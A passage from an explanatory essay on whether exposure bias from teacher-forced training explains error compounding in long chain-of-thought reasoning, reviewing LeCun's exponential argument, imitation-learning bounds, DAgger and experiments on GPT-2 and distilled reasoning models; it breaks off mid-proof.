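# Does exposure bias explain error compounding in long chain-of-thought reasoning?

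## Teacher forcing, exposure bias and compounding error

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a language model learns and how it writes. For most of its training, the model predicts the next word of text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers named the problem in 2015, when they were concerned with systems that wrote captions and translations about a sentence long. Reasoning models now write thousands of words of working before they answer, and exposure bias has become a common explanation for errors in this working. On this account, one mistake leaves the model with text unlike anything it learned from, so it makes another, and the errors compound. The explanation is plausible, but long chains of steps also fail for reasons unrelated to training, and the causes are hard to tell apart.

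### How a model learns and how it writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens already in place, the prefix, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the text is a worked multiplication, 17 × 24, in three steps:

17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408.

When the prefix is the question, the first step and "17 × 4 =", a good model puts nearly all its probability on 68.

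Developers train models on such text by teacher forcing, a term that Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced in 1989. At every position, the model predicts from the reference text, not from its own earlier predictions. If it gives 58 a higher probability than 68 in the second step, training penalises the error there and adjusts the model's parameters to make 68 more likely. The third step still begins from a prefix that contains 68, so the error doesn't carry over.

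This arrangement is more than a convenience. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Training a model to make the reference texts as probable as possible therefore means training it on reference prefixes, as Schmidt (2019) points out in *Generalization in Generation*.

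After training, the model has no reference text to predict from. It picks a token, appends it to the prefix and predicts again from the longer prefix, until it produces an end marker. Models that work this way are called autoregressive, and the process is called free-running generation. If the model now writes 17 × 4 = 58, the 58 is still in the prefix when the model computes the third step.

The three-step working is a very short chain of thought. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps improves its accuracy, and developers have since built reasoning models that produce a long trace before the answer, often with a length limit that users can set. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) recounts this history and cautions, citing earlier experiments, that a trace is not a reliable record of the computation behind the answer, since models sometimes rely on cues that their traces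 never mention. An error in a trace therefore does not always cause the wrong answer that follows it.

Reasoning models usually go through two kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses teacher forcing again, this time on chosen example traces. Most of these traces are off-policy, meaning that people or other models wrote them, not the model being trained. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem such as 17 × 24, a program checks whether the final answer is 408, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more probable. These attempts are on-policy, so the model trains on prefixes it wrote itself. This appears to remove the mismatch between the prefixes in training and those in generation, which makes reasoning models an interesting test of the exposure bias explanation.

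### The origin of the term

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described exposure bias some months before it was given that name. They studied networks that caption images, parse sentences and recognise speech. Such a network trains with the true previous token as input but then runs with its own. They feared that early mistakes would grow quickly, because a mistake can put the network in a state that it never met in training. Their remedy was to mix the two kinds of input during training. At each position, the network receives at random either the true previous token or one that it has just generated, and the mix shifts from mostly true tokens to mostly generated ones as training proceeds.

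On image captioning, this raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Training on the network's own tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2, so exposure to its own output does not help a network that cannot yet do the task. Using random tokens in place of the network's own gave 29.2, which is still above the baseline. Random words do not resemble what the network would write, so some of the benefit probably came from noise in general. For parsing, Bengio and colleagues could not say whether their method had reduced the mismatch or only curbed overfitting.

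Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, coined "exposure bias" for what happens when a model is trained only on the data and never on its own predictions. They also found a flaw in the coin-flipping method. Its target is always the next word of the reference, whatever the model has put in the prefix. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the method teaches it to write "walk" a second time.

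Their alternative resembles a small-scale version of RLVR. The model generated a whole sentence, received a single reward for the sentence's overlap with the reference, and learned from that reward through REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A randomly initialized model would almost never produce a good sentence, because a vocabulary of some 10,000 words allows far too many possible sentences. So Ranzato and colleagues began with teacher forcing and gradually let the model generate more of its own text. Current practice also starts with imitation and then uses reinforcement learning.

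### Exposure bias and error propagation

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* that exposure bias and error propagation are different concepts, though papers often conflate them. Exposure bias concerns the difference between training and use, while error propagation is the damage a mistake does to what follows. Schmidt also distinguishes teacher forcing, as the cause, "if any", from exposure bias, as the symptom.

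Suppose a model has written 17 × 4 = 58. If it continues with 340 + 58 = 398, the addition is correct and the final answer is wrong only because the product was wrong, which is propagation. If it writes 340 + 58 = 388, it has made a new mistake. Exposure bias is at work if the model makes such mistakes more often after a wrong product than after a correct one because its training texts had only correct products at that step. The model may also recover, for example by rechecking 7 × 4 = 28, carrying the 2, and correcting 58 to 68 before it continues.

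Marking the third step against the reference value of 408 would count 398 as an addition error, even though the model added correctly from its previous state. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by using two measures. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which the model moves correctly from its previous state to the next, whether or not the previous state was right. Task accuracy is the share in which it completes all the steps without a mistake. The continuation to 398 fails on task accuracy, but its addition counts as correct for step accuracy.

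Compounding error is the growth of total error with the number of steps, whatever the cause. Exposure bias is one possible cause. Imitation learning theorists have shown that such a mismatch between training and inference can make total error grow with the square of the number of steps. There is also a much simpler argument for compounding that doesn't assume a mismatch.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun of New York University and Meta put it forward on 24 March 2023 at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* His MIT slides from that July, LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, have it in a few lines. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

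P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign". In a thread after the debate, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs inevitably err") reproduces, he allowed that further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, might make e smaller, but held that the exponential would remain.

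With 99% accuracy at each step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the error rate per step is e, the chance of an error-free run falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) steps, which is close to 0.693/e when e is small.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
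| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,931 steps |

Sinha and colleagues use the same formula, which LeCun took as proof that autoregressive models are doomed, to show why the last fraction of a per cent of accuracy matters. Each row of the table removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. The gain in accuracy shrinks from row to row, but the achievable length grows about tenfold each time.

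The argument assumes that every step has the same chance of error, independent of the other steps, and that errors are never repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions by separating constancy from independence. LeCun has become more explicit about the independence condition. His Harvard slides of March 2024, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), showed the formula without it, but in an interview the same month he called independence "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By September 2025, his slides included the words "assuming independence of errors" above the equation (LeCun, 2025).

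*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that assuming independent errors is hard to defend because a model conditions each new token on all its previous output. If errors are not independent, (1 − e)ⁿ can misstate the share of traces without errors. The true share is higher if errors cluster in a few traces and lower if the error rate rises as the text gets longer.

The assumption of no repair matters more for chains of thought. In the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter dismissed the argument solely because a model that thinks aloud can write a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise along the way. Miranda proposes a simple alternative in which a trace moves between two states, on track and off track, with a chance e of going off track and a chance r of returning at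 each step. The share of traces on track then settles near r/(e + r). With illustrative values of 1% for e and 5% for r, about 83% of traces are on track at step 100, compared with LeCun's 37%. In this model, even a modest rate of repair makes the share level off instead of falling exponentially toward zero.

A defender of LeCun could answer that a trace which errs and then repairs itself still ends in a correct answer, so it never left the set of correct answers. This preserves the formula, but e then becomes the chance of an error that the model will never repair, which nobody can estimate by counting all errors. For a trace of 10,000 tokens to succeed half the time, e would have to be about 0.007% per token. That rate is implausibly low for errors of every kind, but much more plausible if only unrepaired errors count.

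Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that the appeal to revision did not address a deeper worry. If a model differs at all from the source of its training text, the differences add up token by token, and a long enough text generated by the model will be very unlike anything in the training data. This is the actual exposure-bias argument, and it does not depend on (1 − e)ⁿ. The reply was that text can be unlike the training data and still be sound. The participant who raised the worry added that the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so models have had plenty of practice at continuing after them, whereas finished scientific papers contain few visible mistakes and corrections. On that view, the damage should be worst in the kinds of reasoning where people rarely publish their mistakes and corrections.

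### Constant and rising error rates

LeCun's curve is not evidence of exposure bias, though it is often cited as such. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step, whether the prefix is its own or the reference, has no exposure bias, yet it completes only 37% of its 100-step runs without an error. Even perfect on-policy training would not change that figure unless it also lowered the 1% error rate.

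When success means a run with no errors, the success rate depends only on the hazard, which is the chance of a first error at each step given that all earlier steps were correct. What the model does after its first mistake doesn't affect this rate, because the run has already failed. But exposure bias is usually described as a problem with what happens after a mistake. It could affect the rate of flawless runs only if the model made errors when continuing correct but unfamiliar prefixes it had generated itself.

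A falling success rate also doesn't show whether the error rate is constant. Suppose a second model's hazard starts at 0.02% and rises by 0.02 percentage points each step, reaching 2% at step 100. It completes about 36% of its 100-step runs, almost the same as the model with a steady 1% hazard. Testing at other lengths would distinguish the two models. The one with the rising hazard completes 77% of 50-step runs and 2% of 200-step runs, compared with 61% and 13% for the steady one.

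That works only if every problem is equally hard. Suppose half the problems have a constant hazard of 0.2% per step and the other half 2%. The hard problems tend to fail earlier, so the average hazard among the remaining problems drops from 1.1% at the first step to about 0.45% at the hundredth, even though no individual problem's hazard has changed. This effect could mask a real rise in hazard within each problem.

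Researchers therefore do better to measure step accuracy directly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers, then one word per turn, and asked them to keep a running sum. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had completed fewer than half of its runs without error. Step accuracy itself fell as the task went on, so the constant rate in LeCun's formula does not describe these models, at least when they answer without thinking first.

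A rising error rate alone does not establish exposure bias. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which suggests that the length of the text itself reduces accuracy. Wrong answers in the history lowered it further, an effect they call self-conditioning. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, a mathematical study of models that reason past the length of their training examples, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) also distinguish the accumulation of errors from their amplification. They find that when the training contexts are short, more training on worked examples can at first increase long-range error and only later stabilize it.

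### What exposure bias predicts

If exposure bias explains why long traces fail, four things should be true, none of which is simply that accuracy falls with length.

1. At the same position in a solution, a model should make more errors after a prefix that it wrote itself than after a reference prefix.
2. The gap between those two error rates should grow with length, as the model's text drifts further from anything in its training data.
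3. Training on self-written prefixes should shrink the gap.
4. All this should hold with the difficulty of the problem fixed.

Wu and colleagues tested how a translation model's own words affect its later output by applying teacher forcing at inference. They let trained models generate sentences normally, then gave the same models the reference words as prefix, and compared the BLEU scores for each half of the sentence. From English to Chinese, reference prefixes raised the first half's score by 1.70 points and the second half's by 2.64, so the gap between the two conditions widened later in the sentence. But even with reference prefixes throughout, the first half scored 9.11 and the second 8.55, so the model's own words did not cause all of the decline.

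The method has a weakness that also matters for reasoning. A sentence has many good translations, and a reference prefix reveals which one the grader expects. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a hint about wording rather than better judgement. In arithmetic, a reference prefix can reveal more. If it contains 340 and 68, the hard part of 17 × 24 is done and only the addition remains. A fair comparison has to judge each step given the prefix that precedes it, and the remaining work has to be equally difficult after a reference prefix and after one the model wrote.

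A model that trains on its own traces may improve because the training prefixes match those it generates, or because the traces bring new information, suit its abilities better or add variety, as the random tokens did for the captioning network. Higher final accuracy is a poor test of the prediction about training because it is compatible with all of these explanations. If exposure bias is the reason, errors after self-written prefixes should fall by more than errors after reference prefixes.

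Comparisons of short and long traces have to hold problem difficulty fixed, because models write longer traces for harder problems. Otherwise, the long traces would contain more errors even if the model handled its own prefixes as well as prefixes written by others.

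## The case that exposure bias causes the compounding

Roboticists encountered this problem before language researchers named it. They trained machines by behaviour cloning, in which a learner imitates an expert's recorded actions and then acts alone. In 2010 they proved how badly the learner's errors could compound. The theorem also applies to language models because teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning.

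Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, uses a driving game to illustrate the problem. A person drives some laps, and the learner fits a rule that maps each screenshot to the person's steering. The rule does almost as well on held-out screenshots as on the training ones, so it has not overfitted, yet when it steers the car, the car soon leaves the road. A small steering error moves the car away from the centre. The view from there is unlike most of the training images, so the next error is more likely, and the car drifts further. The person rarely drove near the edge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back.

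Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about reasoning models in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*. Teacher forcing keeps a model's own mistakes out of the prefix, so they conclude that the model "never learns to recover from failure". When it makes a flawed step, they expect it to treat the step as sound and keep reasoning from it until the logic collapses. This is a prediction from a position paper, not an experimental result.

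### The quadratic bound

The theory applies to text if the prefix is treated as the situation, the next token or step as the action, and the writer of the reference text as the expert. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that, under this mapping, teacher forcing and behaviour cloning minimise the same loss, apart from a constant that does not depend on the model.

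Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the number of errors in behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps. A learner that errs at an average rate e on the expert's prefixes can make up to T²e errors over T steps on its own. Sokolov (2018) goes through the proof in the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*. The proof is easiest to follow if every prefix has exactly one right next step and each wrong step counts as one error.

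1. Let e_t be the chance that the learner chooses wrongly at step t when the expert wrote the prefix.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner's prefix is identical to the expert's. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most e_t.
3. The chance of at least one mistake by step t is at most e₁ + … + e_t.
4. Low error on the expert's prefixes guarantees nothing about what the learner does after a mistake. In the worst case, every later step is wrong too, so the chance that step t is wrong can be as high as the sum in line 3.
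5. Adding these sums over all T steps counts e₁ T times, e₂ T − 1 times, and so on down to e_T, which counts once.

If the error rate is the same at every step, the total is

e + 2e + … + Te = eT(T + 1)/2

which is roughly half of T²e.

Suppose a solution has 100 steps and the error rate is 0.001 per step. If the model repairs every error immediately, it makes 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 wrong steps on average. If it never repairs an error, and every later step is wrong as a result, it makes about 5, or fifty times as many. In both cases, about 90% of runs contain no error, as LeCun's formula predicts. The difference comes entirely from the other 10%, where a mistake spoils about one step with repair and about fifty without it.

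The full T²e, or 10 wrong steps in this example, is possible if the errors come early. Sokolov describes a learner that can go wrong only at its first step. Over 100 steps, a 10% chance of error there averages 0.001 per step. The mistake leads to a state the expert never visited, where this learner always chooses wrongly. It therefore makes 0.1 × 100 = 10 errors on average. In a chain of thought, the equivalent would be misreading the question in the first line.

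A second example shows that errors can grow quadratically even if a model gets no worse after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit it to Matti Kääriäinen. A classifier labels a sequence in which all the labels happen to be the same, and it copies the previous label 99.9% of the time, so it errs once in a thousand predictions when given the correct previous label. When given its own previous output, it stays wrong after a copying error until another one flips the label back, and it makes about 4.7 errors over 100 labels. The classifier copies as accurately after a mistake as before it, so the extra errors come from error propagation. A defender of the exposure bias explanation could reply that the classifier relies on the previous label only because that label was always right in training.

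Takanami and Pehlevan find a similar pattern in their mathematical model of chain-of-thought training. Mean squared error grows quadratically when errors go uncorrected but aren't magnified, and exponentially when the model's dynamics magnify them. Quadratic growth is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons less well after making mistakes.

### When the worst case applies

Ross and colleagues also proved a milder bound, uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the total cost grows at most linearly with T. If the expert cannot undo the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. With u = 5 in the example above, the learner makes at most 0.5 wrong steps on average.

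However, e in this bound is the error rate on the learner's own prefixes, not on the expert's. So a mistake must be possible to undo, and the learner must also choose as the expert would after making it. Mistakes in written reasoning can usually be undone, since anyone who has written 17 × 4 = 58 can recompute the product on the next line. The case for exposure bias is that a model that has seen only correct working may not have learned to recompute.

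How quickly the loss grows with length also depends on what is scored. An exercise from Sergey Levine's course at Berkeley, posted on the site of the Paris computer science laboratory LAMSADE, has students prove that the loss is of order T²e when every step counts but only Te when only the last state counts. Benchmarks for reasoning models mostly grade the final answer. In the 100-step example, a model that never repairs an error still gets at most about 10% of its answers wrong, because each answer can fail only once. Doubling the length of a solution can roughly quadruple the number of wrong steps, but not the number of wrong answers.

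T may also be too large a value for the formula. Bagnell suggests replacing it with the effective horizon, which is how long a single mistake can keep causing others. The horizon is short for a slip in a side calculation that the model never uses again, but long for a wrong definition at the start of a proof. Tighter bounds also hold for log loss, the objective that language models minimise, so T²e does not predict how a language model will behave.

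Generating text also differs from steering a car. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), a paper on models that reason partly in internal vectors instead of words, points out that a wrong token is still one the model met in training. It contrasts this with purely internal reasoning, where each small deviation passes straight into the next input and the deviations add up, much as they do when a car drifts. But familiar tokens can still form an unfamiliar prefix, such as "17 × 4 = 58", which a model has probably seen very few times even though it has seen the number 58 often.

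### DAgger

If the trouble is that the expert's recordings lack the situations the learner gets into, the remedy is to collect data from those situations. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds:

1. Train a learner on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
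4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again, and return to step 2.

With DAgger, the learner in the multiplication example would write 17 × 4 = 58, and the expert would supply the correction as the next step. This gives the learner a new target that fits what it has written, whereas the scheduled sampling of Bengio and colleagues kept the original reference as the target.

With the expert's answers, the training error estimates the error rate on the learner's own states, which removes the quadratic term whenever mistakes are recoverable. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one learner in the series has a total cost that exceeds the expert's by at most uTe plus a constant, where e is the lowest error rate that any learner of the chosen kind could reach on all the collected states. If the recovery states are too hard for such a learner, e will be high and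 the guarantee will be weak. DAgger also needs an expert who can respond to any state. For language models, the nearest equivalent of DAgger is distillation on text that the student wrote.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. Ordinary behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps from the human driver, because the laps were very similar. According to Bagnell, the kart fell off three or four times a lap. With DAgger and the same amount of data, it almost never fell after 5 training rounds and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never demonstrated what to do when right up against one.

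These experiments are good evidence that exposure bias caused the failures. The falls stopped when the states in the training data changed, while the expert, the type of learner and the quantity of data stayed the same. Adding more data from the expert's states did not help. Comparable evidence for language models would have to show that changing the states in the training data reduces error compounding and that adding more expert data does not.

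### Accumulated error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues looked for the same compounding in text. They used the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Their method is still one of the clearest attempts to separate compounding from the ordinary error rate.

They gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of 20,000 passages from Wikipedia and let it continue each one up to a length of 512. At each position, they measured how far its probabilities were from those of an "oracle", a stand-in for the ideal author. On reference prefixes, as in teacher forcing, the average difference gives a baseline error per token, e. On GPT-2's own prefixes, the differences add up to a total, R. If errors do not compound, R after l tokens should be about l × e. The excess is

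(R − l × e) / (l × e)

and Arora and colleagues attribute all of it to exposure bias.

R grew nearly quadratically with length, and the excess grew nearly linearly. The excess also depended on how the researchers picked tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable, and sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely, and top-k and top-p exclude the least probable ones.

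| Method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, top-p | 49% | 22% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, top-k | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

Human text repeats about 3% of its four-token sequences. With greedy search, GPT-2 wrote over and over that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December.

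Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, does not capture any of this. It summarises how much probability the model gives to each token of a held-out text when the prefix also comes from that text, so it measures only the baseline e. Arora and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9997 between log perplexity and the baseline error, but only 0.40 between log perplexity and the average error on GPT-2's own prefixes. A developer who tracked only perplexity would not notice if the model's output deteriorated badly in free-running generation.

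The curve bends upwards, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. An excess of 61% means that the total was about 1.6 times what it would have been without compounding, whereas the worst-case quadratic bound would allow it to be hundreds of times as large at these lengths.

The measurement also has weak points. The oracle was itself a GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia text by teacher forcing, so its probabilities are least reliable on odd, model-written prefixes, which are the ones that matter here. The method of picking tokens changed the excess by a factor of almost three for the same model, and Arora and colleagues did not compare teacher forcing with other training methods. A low excess also does not mean that a text is correct. At temperature 1.2, which had the lowest excess, GPT-2 generated a passage in which General Grant was arrested at the "Battle of Camp Amish", an invention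 that would count as an error in a chain of thought.

### Small models trained on long traces

Developers often teach small models to reason by fine-tuning them on the reasoning traces of large ones, and the most striking recent evidence comes from this practice. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 mathematics problems with correct traces by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They then measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

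Training on 8,000 traces made the models less accurate. Gemma-3-1B did worst, dropping from 24% to about 6%. Even the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, dropped from 50% to 45%. The answers also became much longer. With more data, accuracy recovered and the answers became shorter again, but the smallest models never regained their original accuracy.

| Model | Effect of more traces |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | well above its original accuracy with 16,000 |
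| Qwen2.5-1.5B | slightly above its original accuracy with 32,000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11% with 220,000, against 14% originally |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15% with 220,000, against 24% originally |

Luo and colleagues explain the decline as a two-stage process. First, the models learn to imitate the style of the long traces. After training on 8,000 examples, the Qwen models reflected on their own work in about 75% of answers, up from under 5%. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, answers with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without it. In the second stage, errors occur and spread more because the answers contain more steps.

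A test of the second stage used 400 arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations, which need no mathematical knowledge or choice of strategy. Most models again got worse after training on 8,000 traces and recovered after training on more. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped by 30% while its average answer grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens.

In one of these problems, for example, the correct answer is 11,440, and Qwen2.5-3B found it in a few lines before the training. After training on 8,000 traces, the model worked correctly as far as 11,250 + 59, then wrote that 11,250 + 50 is 11,290, which is ten too low. It repeated this mistake in at least three later checks and declared the result correct. It also tried adding in another order, made a different mistake, found that the two results disagreed, and rejected the second method as invalid. Its final answer was 11,430, which is too low by the ten lost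 in the first mistake.

This is a kind of compounding, and the failed checks are consistent with the claim that such models haven't learned to recover from errors. But the example doesn't show why the model kept repeating the error. It may have copied its earlier line, or it may have become bad at that sum regardless of the prefix. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving it the same sum after a correct prefix, which Luo and colleagues did not do.

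Longer answers could account for much of the decline without any exposure bias. Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems in 600 tokens, with a constant chance per token of making an error that it never repairs. If its answers become six times as long, it will solve 0.95⁶, or about 74%, at the same error rate. But length alone doesn't fully explain the decline, since most of the models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), including small ones, could follow a clean chain of 128 logical steps.

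Undertraining is another possible explanation. Luo and colleagues' settings give about 3,000 to 4,000 parameter updates for every dataset size, so the smallest runs did not simply stop too soon. But each update used 8 traces in the smallest runs and 128 in the largest, at the same learning rate. The models with 8,000 traces therefore learned from fewer distinct examples, trained on each one four times, and took noisier steps, any of which could damage a small model.

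Exposure bias does not easily explain the recovery. In the kart game, more of the expert's laps did not help, because the learner was still unprepared for the edge of the track. Here, more of DeepSeek-R1's traces did help, although they were all off-policy. A defender of the explanation could answer that, unlike the expert's laps, these traces include checking and second attempts, so a model trained on enough of them may learn how to recover from errors. If so, fixing exposure bias depends partly on what the reference text contains, and whether the model wrote that text itself matters less than the theory suggests.

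Luo and colleagues also continued training three of the small Qwen models with RLVR, in which the models learn from their own attempts. If a mismatch in prefixes had caused the damage, this should have repaired it. The models that had started with 8,000 traces remained less accurate than models that had skipped the traces, while those that had started with 128,000 improved quickly and overtook both other groups. This suggests that the 8,000 traces did harm that training on self-written prefixes could not easily reverse. It doesn't rule out exposure bias, because a badly damaged model produces few successful attempts to learn from.

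None of the experiments in *Through the Valley* changes only who wrote the training prefixes, so they cannot separate exposure bias from rival explanations. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) offers one such explanation, in which students fail because they copy the reasoning habits in the teacher's traces too closely. When the traces often branch into new approaches without following any of them far, students learn to do the same and get trapped in redundant exploration.

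*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) comes closer to a direct measurement. It compares a student, Qwen3-4B, with two much larger teachers after fine-tuning the student on their traces. The student was much less confident than its teacher about the steps in the teacher's traces, and the gap grew as the reasoning got longer. The paper attributes this to exposure bias. But because the teacher wrote these prefixes, the gap shows that the student had not fully learned the teacher's steps. Exposure bias would require a further loss of accuracy when the student continues from a prefix it wrote itself.

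## The case that the mismatch matters little

Researchers looked for that further loss in ordinary text years before reasoning models existed, and found less than they expected from the theory. Theorists later showed that models trained with log loss, as language models are, can avoid the quadratic bound under conditions that reasoning models only partly meet.

### Early measurements

Translations often get worse from the first word to the last, and researchers used to blame error propagation. Wu and colleagues tested this by training some models to write sentences backwards. If propagation were the main cause, these models should have translated the end of the sentence better than the beginning, because they write the end first. But from German to English, the left half scored higher than the right whether the model wrote forwards (10.17 BLEU against 8.39) or backwards (9.41 against 7.83).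 In translations into Japanese, the right half was better in both directions.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to grammar. English usually puts the main subject first and adds detail later, which makes the beginning easier to predict, whereas Japanese puts the modifiers first. Their test with reference prefixes showed some error propagation in both directions, but not enough to explain the decline. Errors late in a proof could also be mistaken for propagation, since the last steps may be harder than the first no matter who wrote the beginning.

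*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He et al., 2019; later renamed *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*) tested whether a model writes worse after its own text than after text from a Wikipedia article. A 16-layer transformer, trained on such articles by teacher forcing, received the first 20 words of an article and 20 to 60 more from either the article or the model itself, then wrote another 20. The ratio for each quality score is the result after article text divided by the result after the model's own text, so 1 means no exposure bias. On five automatic scores, every ratio lay between 0.998 and 1.008. Only the ratio for diversity rose as the added text got longer, from 1.002 to 1.008.

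Human raters, who scored the continuations from 0 to 5, found slightly larger gaps. These did not clearly grow with length either.

| Length of prefix | Quality after article text | Quality after model's text | Consistency after article text | Consistency after model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

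Some of the gap in consistency is inevitable because the raters judged how well each continuation fitted its context, and the model's own text was a worse context.

The model also recovered from deliberate damage. BLEU was 6% to 10% higher after intact prefixes than after prefixes whose words He and colleagues had shuffled, but the difference shrank as the model wrote further. This recovery was a return to fluent text. Raters judged whether passages were grammatical, informative and logical, but nobody checked claims such as one that an air vice marshal flew Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. A reasoning model that writes 17 × 4 = 58 can continue fluently and still reach the wrong answer. The prefixes were also no longer than about 100 words, whereas a reasoning model writes thousands.

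Arora and colleagues later found an excess error of 39% when they sampled from GPT-2 in the same way, but they followed the text for longer, up to 512 tokens, and used a harsher measure. The distances that He and colleagues used to compare the model's next-word probabilities with the correct ones have a fixed maximum. Arora and colleagues' measure, which *DistillLens* (2026) adapts to compare a student model with its teacher, adds up the logarithms of probability ratios. These have no maximum, so a few words to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate the total.

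Schmidt doubted that exposure bias was a separate problem. A model with enough capacity can match its training texts perfectly under teacher forcing, so any failure must concern texts it has not seen, and is therefore a failure to generalise. On this view, scheduled sampling and similar remedies work by regularisation: they disturb training enough to stop the model from relying on the exact texts. This would explain why random words helped the captioning network. Schmidt also noted that researchers had judged the remedies by small gains in likelihood on held-out text, which any good regulariser could produce.

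The argument only restates the problem. A prefix that contains a wrong product is an example of text the model has not seen. Developers still need to know whether more reference text would teach the model to handle such prefixes, or whether it has to train on text it generates itself.

### A bound that does not grow with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that enough reference text can be sufficient. They studied behaviour cloning with log loss. Suppose that training chooses among M possible models using N traces by an expert, and that R is the highest total reward a trace can earn. If the expert always has one right next step, and is itself one of the M models, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

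8R × ln(2M/δ) / N

The bound does not depend on the number of steps, T. With a million possible models, 15,300 traces and 99% confidence, the loss in reward is at most 1% of the highest reward, whether the traces have 100 steps or 10,000.

The result depends on parameter sharing, where the model uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, ln M grows in proportion to T, so the bound depends on length again. The result also depends on R, which is 1 at every length if only the final answer earns a reward. If every step earns a reward, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T, as DAgger's does when mistakes are easy to undo.

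The proof avoids the quadratic term by looking at whole traces from the start:

1. Let ρ be the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a trace. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward. If they do, the learner loses at most R, so its expected loss is at most Rρ.
2. The value of ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner writes the trace. Until their first disagreement they write the same text, so it makes no difference whose prefixes are in place.
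3. The log losses of the tokens in a trace add up to the log loss of the whole trace. Training therefore fits the distribution of whole traces. A standard result bounds the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far two distributions differ, between the learner's traces and the expert's by 2 ln(M/δ)/N.
4. When the expert has one right step at each point, ρ is at most four times that distance.

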